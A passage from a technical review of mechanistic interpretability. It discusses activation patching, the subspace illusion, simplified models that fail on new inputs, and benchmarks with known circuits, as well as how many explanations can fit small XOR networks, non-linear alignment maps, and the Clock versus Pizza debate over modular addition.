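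Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared two kinds of replacement in GPT-2 small, using prompts like "The organization estimates that 50-". The model normally continues with a number 88.1% of the time, often one that is somewhat larger. They either added random noise to the prompt's number or replaced it with a different number, and fed the result to one head at a time or to all heads:

| Heads affected | Chance of a number, with noise | Chance of a number, with a different number |
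|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 82.5% | 88.0% |
| 6.1 | 83.9% | 88.3% |
| All | 26.9% | 88.1% |

Corrupting a number token with noise makes heads 5.6 and 6.1 look important, but they may only help the model recognise that the token is a number. Replacing the number with a different one keeps that information intact, so the test picks out heads that depend on which number it is. This replacement suits a comparison between two algorithms for choosing a larger number, whereas studying how the model recognises numbers at all would require replacing the number with a word.

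Swapping can combine natural activations in ways that would not occur naturally. After the key swap in A B C D A, the record at B indicates that C came before it, while the model's other activations still reflect a text in which A came before B. One remedy is to repeat the experiment with many different pairs of texts and include swaps between positions with the same record. These swaps should have no effect under any of the rival algorithms.

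### The subspace illusion

Interventions on subspaces have a special problem, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda described in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). A small example shows how it arises. Let a component output two numbers:

- The first is −1 for one kind of input and 1 for another, but later layers ignore it.
- The second would push the answer towards "yes" if it were positive, but on real inputs it is always 0.

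The component therefore has no part in telling the two kinds of input apart. Now take the base vector $(-1, 0)$ and the source vector $(1, 0)$, and patch only along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)$. The difference between the vectors is $(2, 0)$, and its projection onto the diagonal is $(1, 1)$, so the patched vector is

$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, and the answer moves towards "yes". The patch caused this by turning a difference that has no effect on later layers into a signal that never occurs in normal operation. The result can look like evidence that the diagonal stores the kind of input and that the model uses it. A search for the most effective subspace could easily pick such a direction, because any change in the output raises a direction's score.

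A simple check is to patch the whole vector. This gives $(1, 0)$, which has no effect on the answer because the second number stays at 0. If patching a subspace has a much larger effect than patching the whole component containing it, there is reason to suspect an illusion.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected that the definition of an illusion also covers some intuitive and desirable explanations. They argued that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their subspaces.

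The whole-component check can mistake a real effect for an illusion. Suppose a component writes the same signal in two places, and later layers add one copy and subtract the other. Patching the whole component changes nothing, because the two copies' effects cancel, even though each effect is real. To distinguish this case from an illusion, researchers can check whether the part of the vector that later layers read also varies on ordinary inputs. It never does in the earlier example, but both copies do in this one. The dispute is therefore a reason to add this check to subspace interventions rather than abandon them.

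### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

Some tests replace part of a network with a simpler version and check whether the behaviour persists. The simpler version may match the original only on inputs like those used to build it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using two-layer transformers trained on strings with 20 bracket types and a maximum nesting depth of 10. The second-layer head attended almost entirely to the last unmatched open bracket, as in the models of Sharma and colleagues.

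Friedman and colleagues reduced the head's queries and keys to the few directions in which they varied most on training strings. With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on strings whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new arrangements, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Tests on familiar arrangements alone would not have revealed that the simplification left out something the original needed for new ones.

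The directions that survived seemed to capture rough features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. An algorithm that attends to a bracket whose depth has the right parity would be a rival to one that attends to a bracket at exactly the right depth. The two are easier to confuse when the test strings contain few brackets at other depths of the same parity.

Friedman and colleagues replaced the head's attention with a version that puts all the weight on the highest-scoring token. The simplified model's predictions matched the original's on every test set except the one with deeper nesting, where the simplified model was slightly more accurate. The original sometimes attended most to the right bracket but put enough weight on others to cause a wrong prediction. The simplified model captured where the head attended most but failed to predict these errors.

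A similar gap appeared in four-layer models trained on Java code. Reducing one head, apparently an induction head, to 16 dimensions left 75% of the model's correct predictions of repeated words unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in other programming languages. The gaps were smaller for predictions such as spaces and keywords, which probably depend more on nearby text.

Building the simplification from more varied data may help, but the simplification may still drop a feature that varies little and matters only in unusual cases. The researcher should therefore work out what each rival explanation predicts for a held-out kind of input, such as a new arrangement of brackets, a greater depth or another language, before looking at the results.

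### Models with a known algorithm

It is hard to judge whether a test has favoured the right algorithm when no one knows which algorithm the model uses. Researchers can instead measure the test's reliability on networks whose algorithm they know, by recording how often it accepts the true algorithm and how often it accepts a false rival. If it accepts the true algorithm 95% of the time and the rival 60% of the time, a pass gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. If it accepts the rival 5% of the time, the ratio is 19.

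Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the network's algorithm is fully known. One could compile two programs that produce the same attention pattern on a set of texts, such as an induction rule and a fixed-distance rule, and check whether a method matches each network to the right program. But compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on them may still fail on an ordinary model.

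Training can produce more realistic examples. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) trains a network to give the right answers under interchange interventions as well as on ordinary inputs. In the addition example, the network would have to answer 12 when it receives the source's value of $S$. This training pushes the network towards a chosen algorithm in chosen places, but doesn't by itself stop other parts from contributing to the answer.

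Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) addressed that problem in InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. Their stricter training method also penalises any effect from parts outside the intended circuit. They found that networks trained this way on programs compiled with Tracr and on a version of the indirect object task kept the intended circuits and had more realistic weights.

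For ordinary models, researchers can test whether a proposed circuit has the properties it should have. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* provides statistical tests for such properties, including minimality, which means that the circuit contains no unnecessary connections. A published circuit for completing code documentation passed the minimality test. Removing 20% of the connections from two other published circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

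*APP* (2025) notes that automated circuit searches can return noisy circuits and leave out components that count against the model's answer. Such a search would tend to miss the negative name movers, and so fail to distinguish an algorithm that only copies from one that copies and then corrects itself.

The largest recent comparison of methods is probably *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), which covers four tasks and five models. The best methods for finding important connections estimated the effect of patching from gradients or learned which connections to keep. The best method for finding variables was a supervised search for subspaces, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons. Most of the benchmark's models are ordinary language models without a known algorithm, so a high score shows that a method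 finds parts with the predicted causal effects, but not that it can pick the right algorithm from a list of rivals.

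## When several explanations pass the same tests

Experiments can rule out rival algorithms, but more than one may remain. Finding out how many would require listing and testing every possible explanation of a network, which nobody can do for a language model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) came close for networks with a handful of neurons, and almost never found that only one explanation remained.

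### Every explanation of a tiny network

These networks are multilayer perceptrons, which pass numbers through layers of neurons and have no attention heads. The main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. One can build XOR from simpler logic gates in many ways, for example by checking that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. An explanation of the network has to specify which gates it uses and which neurons compute them.

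Méloux and colleagues compared two strategies:

- **Circuit first.** Find a part of the network that gives the right answers by itself, then work out which gate each of its neurons computes. They tried every possible part, kept those that made no errors, and listed all the consistent ways to assign gates to neurons.
- **Algorithm first.** Write down a formula for XOR, then look for neurons that correspond to its intermediate values. They tried two formulas in every possible place and accepted a placement only if interchange interventions gave the predicted answer every time.

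| Strategy | What passed | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 85 circuits, with an average of 535.8 gate assignments each | 45,543 |
| Algorithm first | Both formulas, in various places | 159 |

One circuit in another XOR network from the same study has 24 possible gate assignments, and the first neuron shows how such numbers arise. Its activation depends on how many of the two inputs are 1, so treating it as a logic gate means choosing a threshold. A threshold of −0.003 makes it a NAND gate (1 unless both inputs are 1), while 0.321 makes it a NOR gate (1 only if both inputs are 0).

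Other assignments differ only on combinations of neuron values that no input produces. If one neuron computes NAND and another computes NOR, the NOR neuron can't be 1 while the NAND neuron is 0. A later neuron that copies NAND therefore has the same value on every input as one that computes "NAND or NOR", but the two count as separate explanations. This makes the circuit-first total less alarming than it looks, because that strategy didn't intervene on the neurons' values. Taking the NAND value from one input and the NOR value from another would create the impossible combination and might distinguish the two explanations.

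The algorithm-first strategy did use such interventions, and it was much more selective. For the second network, Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 XOR formulas up to a certain depth, and only four passed. Two of the four were

$$\neg(A \wedge B) \wedge (A \vee B) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg\big((A \wedge B) \vee \neg(A \vee B)\big)$$

Each checks whether both inputs are 1 and whether at least one is. They differ only in which intermediate results they negate, so one could reasonably call them the same algorithm.

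Larger networks had more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number per network rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the other strategy. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation, and the circuit-first counts are underestimates because the search skipped the densest circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one circuit-first explanation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because it left fewer neurons spare.

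### From perceptrons to transformers

It is unclear how far these results apply to transformers. A network with two binary inputs has only four input combinations, and so 16 pairs of base and source, which means an algorithm has to pass very few distinct tests. A language model accepts an enormous number of texts, and each new kind of text is another chance to eliminate a rival explanation. But a transformer also has far more places where an explanation could be located. It is also redundant, since some heads can take over when others are ablated, and this is one reason why many different circuits can pass the same tests.

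Méloux and colleagues did one check on a larger network, a perceptron with two layers of 128 neurons that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, which have only three neurons each, contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' behaviour. Each of these, combined with all of the earlier layers, forms a circuit for the whole network. The check did not cover how the circuits could be interpreted, and the network still had no attention.

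They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why it would. This seems fair, although the counts are a poor guide to how many explanations of a language model would pass the same tests.

### Maps that fit any algorithm

An interchange intervention also requires a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. Researchers usually restrict themselves to linear maps, as when they swap only a subspace of an activation vector. The mathematical definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without it. With any invertible function $\phi$ as the map, the new activation is

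$$h_{\text{new}} = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_{\text{base}})\text{ with some coordinates taken from }\phi(h_{\text{source}})\big)$$

They proved that, for a suitable choice of $\phi$, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs lead to the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible output.
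- The algorithm's variables can be matched to parts of the network in the order in which the network computes them.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption is less restrictive than it may seem. Sutter and colleagues also proved that, if one ignores rounding, a transformer with random initial weights almost surely satisfies it.

The earlier example of a network that adds three numbers suggests why the theorem holds. One algorithm first computes $S = a + b$, and the other first computes $T = b + c$. Because each input has its own activations, $\phi$ can act as a lookup table. For the input 1, 2, 3, it can put $S = 3$ in one coordinate and $c = 3$ in another. When a swap replaces $S$ with 9, the inverse map can return whatever activations make the later layers output 12. A different lookup table can do the same for $T$, so that the network outputs 13 when $T$ becomes 12. Both algorithms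 then pass, even if the network computes neither $S$ nor $T$.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on the indirect object task. They tested a simple algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order "A and B … A" or "A and B … B". A non-linear map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia models with random weights at every size tested, from 31 to 410 million parameters. These models can't do the task at all, so the accuracy must have come from the map.

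The largest of these models began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was close to perfect at every stage. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly along with the model's, but was sometimes higher, so linear maps may have contributed something as well.

In practice, the maps were more limited than the theorem implies. In another task, a small network had to judge whether two pairs of vectors were of the same type, with the vectors equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Non-linear maps aligned the network almost perfectly with two of three proposed algorithms, but reached only about 50% accuracy for the third, which stores the first vector. Follow-up experiments suggested that the map was too small. On the indirect object task, maps trained on some names also had low accuracy on sentences with other names.

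### Should the maps be linear?

One reply is to allow only linear maps. This restriction is easiest to defend for a transformer, because attention heads and MLP layers begin by applying linear maps to the residual stream (after normalisation). If a variable has its own linear subspace, the next component can read it directly, whereas decoding it with a lookup table would take far more computation.

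However, networks don't have to store every variable this way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) points to small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols non-linearly. The paper reports no known case of a pretrained large language model shown to represent a causal variable non-linearly, so the restriction may do little harm in practice so far. It also cites a suggestion from neuroscience that even arbitrary linear maps may be too permissive.

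Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. Linear maps make sense if there is reason to think the variable is represented linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to trade the map's complexity against its accuracy, with no agreed way to do so. Testing the map on new names seems to be the most useful check they report, since it exposed the overfitted maps without assuming anything about how the model stores information.

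### The Clock and the Pizza

Two explanations that both pass for good reasons may still describe the same algorithm, as the two XOR formulas do. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so $8 + 6 = 2$ on a 12-hour dial. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers $a$ and $b$ modulo 59 and concluded that the transformers learned two different algorithms.

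Both algorithms start by placing each number on a circle. With $w = 2\pi k/p$, where $p$ is the modulus and $k$ is a whole number that determines the spacing, the number $a$ becomes the point

$$E_a = (\cos wa,\ \sin wa)$$

The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb$$

The sine works similarly. The model then gives each possible answer $c$ the logit $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is the right answer.

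The Pizza algorithm takes the point halfway between $E_a$ and $E_b$:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of 10 and 6 lies in the direction of 8. Both sums equal 4, and 2 and 8 are opposite each other, so the two midpoints are on the same line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, surrounded by two opposite slices of the "pizza". Doubling the angle turns both directions into 4. The MLP layer can do this approximately with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$. The resulting logit is

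$$\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It has no counterpart in the Clock algorithm:

| Sum on a 12-hour dial | Right answer | Its logit, Clock | Its logit, Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 10 + 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza algorithm fails for numbers directly opposite each other on a circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. Trained networks reduce this problem by using several circles with different values of $k$, so that numbers nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

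### What attention does in each account

In the Pizza algorithm, attention only has to add the two tokens' vectors, which equal attention weights can do. The Clock algorithm has to multiply the two inputs. An attention head can do this because it multiplies a value vector by an attention weight, and that weight can depend on a different token. Zhong and colleagues therefore expected attention to determine which algorithm a model learns. But *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) describes the Clock as multiplying in the MLP layer, so the accounts differ on what attention does even within the Clock.

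To vary the role of attention, Zhong and colleagues replaced the attention table $A$ with

$$A' = \alpha A + (1-\alpha)J$$

where every entry of $J$ is 1. With $\alpha = 0$, the head treats all tokens alike whatever the input, so its pattern provides no evidence about the algorithm. With $\alpha = 1$, it is an ordinary attention head. They compared two example models, using two measures. Gradient symmetricity is the cosine similarity between the effects of the two input vectors on a logit. Distance irrelevance is near 0 if the difference between the two numbers determines the right answer's logit, as the Pizza formula predicts.

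| Measure | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the constant-attention model, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the model's logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. The model's accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between the two numbers, while the ordinary model's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

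Across many models, the measures changed quite sharply from Pizza to Clock as $\alpha$ increased, with wider models changing at a higher $\alpha$. Some models seemed to combine the two algorithms, using some circles for Pizza and others for Clock. Many used neither, and only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task placed the numbers on clear circles.

### One algorithm or two?

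Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that both kinds of network use the same algorithm. They looked at the MLP neurons just after attention and grouped them by $k$. Earlier work had found that, before the ReLU (which sets negative values to zero), a neuron's value is approximately

$$\cos(wa + \varphi_L) + \cos(wb + \varphi_R)$$

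The neuron's two phases, $\varphi_L$ and $\varphi_R$, determine which values of $a$ and $b$ it responds to most strongly. If the two phases are equal, the formula becomes

$$(\cos wa + \cos wb)\cos\varphi - (\sin wa + \sin wb)\sin\varphi$$

The terms in brackets are twice the coordinates of the Pizza midpoint. So if every neuron in the group has equal phases, the group depends only on the midpoint, and its values form a disc. If the phases vary independently, the group keeps both original points, and its values form a torus (the surface of a ring). Under these assumptions, the group can't form the plain circle that the Clock account predicts.

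In 703 trained models, the neurons' phases were mostly close to equal, with both constant and ordinary attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also examined one of the models that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in its group of neurons, which formed the same disc as in a Pizza model. The distributions for constant and ordinary attention were only about 0.02 apart on a statistical measure of difference, while each was about 0.1 from the distribution for a perceptron that adds the two input vectors. All these differences were statistically significant, so the networks are very similar but not identical.

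This is good evidence that attention in the supposed Clock networks mostly adds the two inputs, but it is less clear that it rules out every difference between the two kinds of network. Zhong and colleagues found that their models differed in gradients and outputs, and a shared disc in the first layer doesn't by itself explain why only one model failed at certain differences between the inputs when it was reduced to a single circle.

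Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and include a perceptron that receives the two inputs side by side and forms a torus. They count it as using the same kind of representation because the disc is a linear projection of the torus. But the projection loses information. On a 12-hour dial, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) have different sums and occupy separate points on the torus, but both land at the centre of the disc. Anyone studying which inputs are hard for a network would therefore have a reason to treat the two as different algorithms.

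*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes Clock and Pizza models at a more abstract level, where both approximate the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates. In a group with $k = 15$, for example, the spacing is $59/15$, or about 4. Other groups have different spacings, and the right answer is the candidate that best fits all of them.

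The two kinds of sorting model described by Gatmiry and colleagues are easier to count as separate, because they respond differently to an ablation and to longer lists. But the number of kinds may depend on the task. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same architecture to break an amount of money into coins, the models were spread more widely between the two extremes.

### Comparing algorithms without identifying them

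*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying it. In the paper, an interpretation is an algorithmic explanation at a chosen level of detail, and an implementation is a network that fits it. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other.

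No one can list every implementation, so their test uses a sample:

1. For each of the two networks, make a variant by changing components that play no causal role in the task. The variant should still have the same interpretation.
2. Check whether the first network's internal vectors are at least as similar to those of its own variant as to those of the second network. Similarity here means how well a linear map can turn one set of vectors into the other.
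3. Do the same starting from the second network.
4. Repeat this $n$ times and let $s$ be the number of times a network's own variant was at least as close.

The score, which they call congruity, is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

Each round has two comparisons, so if a network's own variant always wins, $s/n$ is 2 and the score is 0. If it wins half the time, the other network is as good a match as the variant, and the score is 1.

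Sun and Toneva first tried the measure on transformers with known algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 transformers for each. Pairs of transformers with the same algorithm had high scores even though their architectures varied, so the scores didn't just reflect a common design. Scores averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between a sorting and a counting algorithm. The measure therefore seems able to detect when two algorithms are related but not the same.

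Earlier studies had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use one circuit for the indirect object task and Pythia models use another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. These scores fit the earlier findings, but the families also differ in architecture and training data, which could make their internal vectors less similar even if they used the same algorithm. A better test would include two models from one family that use different algorithms, or two from different families that use the same one.

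They also compared GPT-2's ordinary next-token prediction with its ability to name a word's part of speech. The score was 0.48 over all tokens, and clearly higher for sentence-ending punctuation, closing brackets and closing quotation marks. They interpret this as a sign that predicting such tokens relies on grammar.

The test has some of the problems it is meant to avoid. Making variants requires knowing which components don't matter, and the results of Méloux and colleagues suggest that there may be several equally good ways to choose them. The similarity measure is linear, so two networks that store the same variables in different non-linear forms could look unrelated. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that equivalence depends on the chosen level of detail, and argue that a definition that doesn't specify one has absurd consequences.

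### What to require of an explanation

Researchers disagree about how much it matters that several explanations can pass the same tests. Some would tighten the criteria until only one remains. The best argument for this is that explanations that have predicted the same results on every test so far may still predict different results in a new situation. For example, someone who had confused single-stage with two-stage sorting models would have been wrong about longer lists.

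Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states, with a reason for any component left out. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different one for having one more component. It may also be impossible to find a unique explanation. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics start from different quantities but make identical predictions, so we can't choose between them by experiment.

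That example is also a good argument for accepting any explanation that lets people predict and control a model's behaviour. Physicists use whichever formulation is more convenient, and their predictions are just as accurate. Méloux and colleagues see the same attitude in part of Wu and colleagues' reply about the subspace illusion, which defends an explanation by arguing that it still supports prediction and manipulation.

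The trouble with this standard is that success depends on which cases one tests. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps controlled the output of random networks perfectly for familiar names but did badly with new ones. Anyone who adopts the standard therefore has to specify the range of inputs and interventions over which an explanation should work, and test it on cases that weren't used to find it.

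Another option is to choose the level of description before comparing explanations, which makes much of the disagreement about modular addition look less serious. Clock and Pizza models are alike in how they narrow down the possible answers, and apparently also in what their first MLP layer receives. They differ in how confident they are about each pair of numbers when reduced to one circle.

But the choice of level can also decide the result in advance. All networks that compute XOR have the same algorithm if the level of detail is coarse enough, and no two trained networks do if it is fine enough. Fixing the level doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues decided before counting that each explanation would assign logic gates to neurons, and more than 45,000 explanations of one small network still passed the tests.
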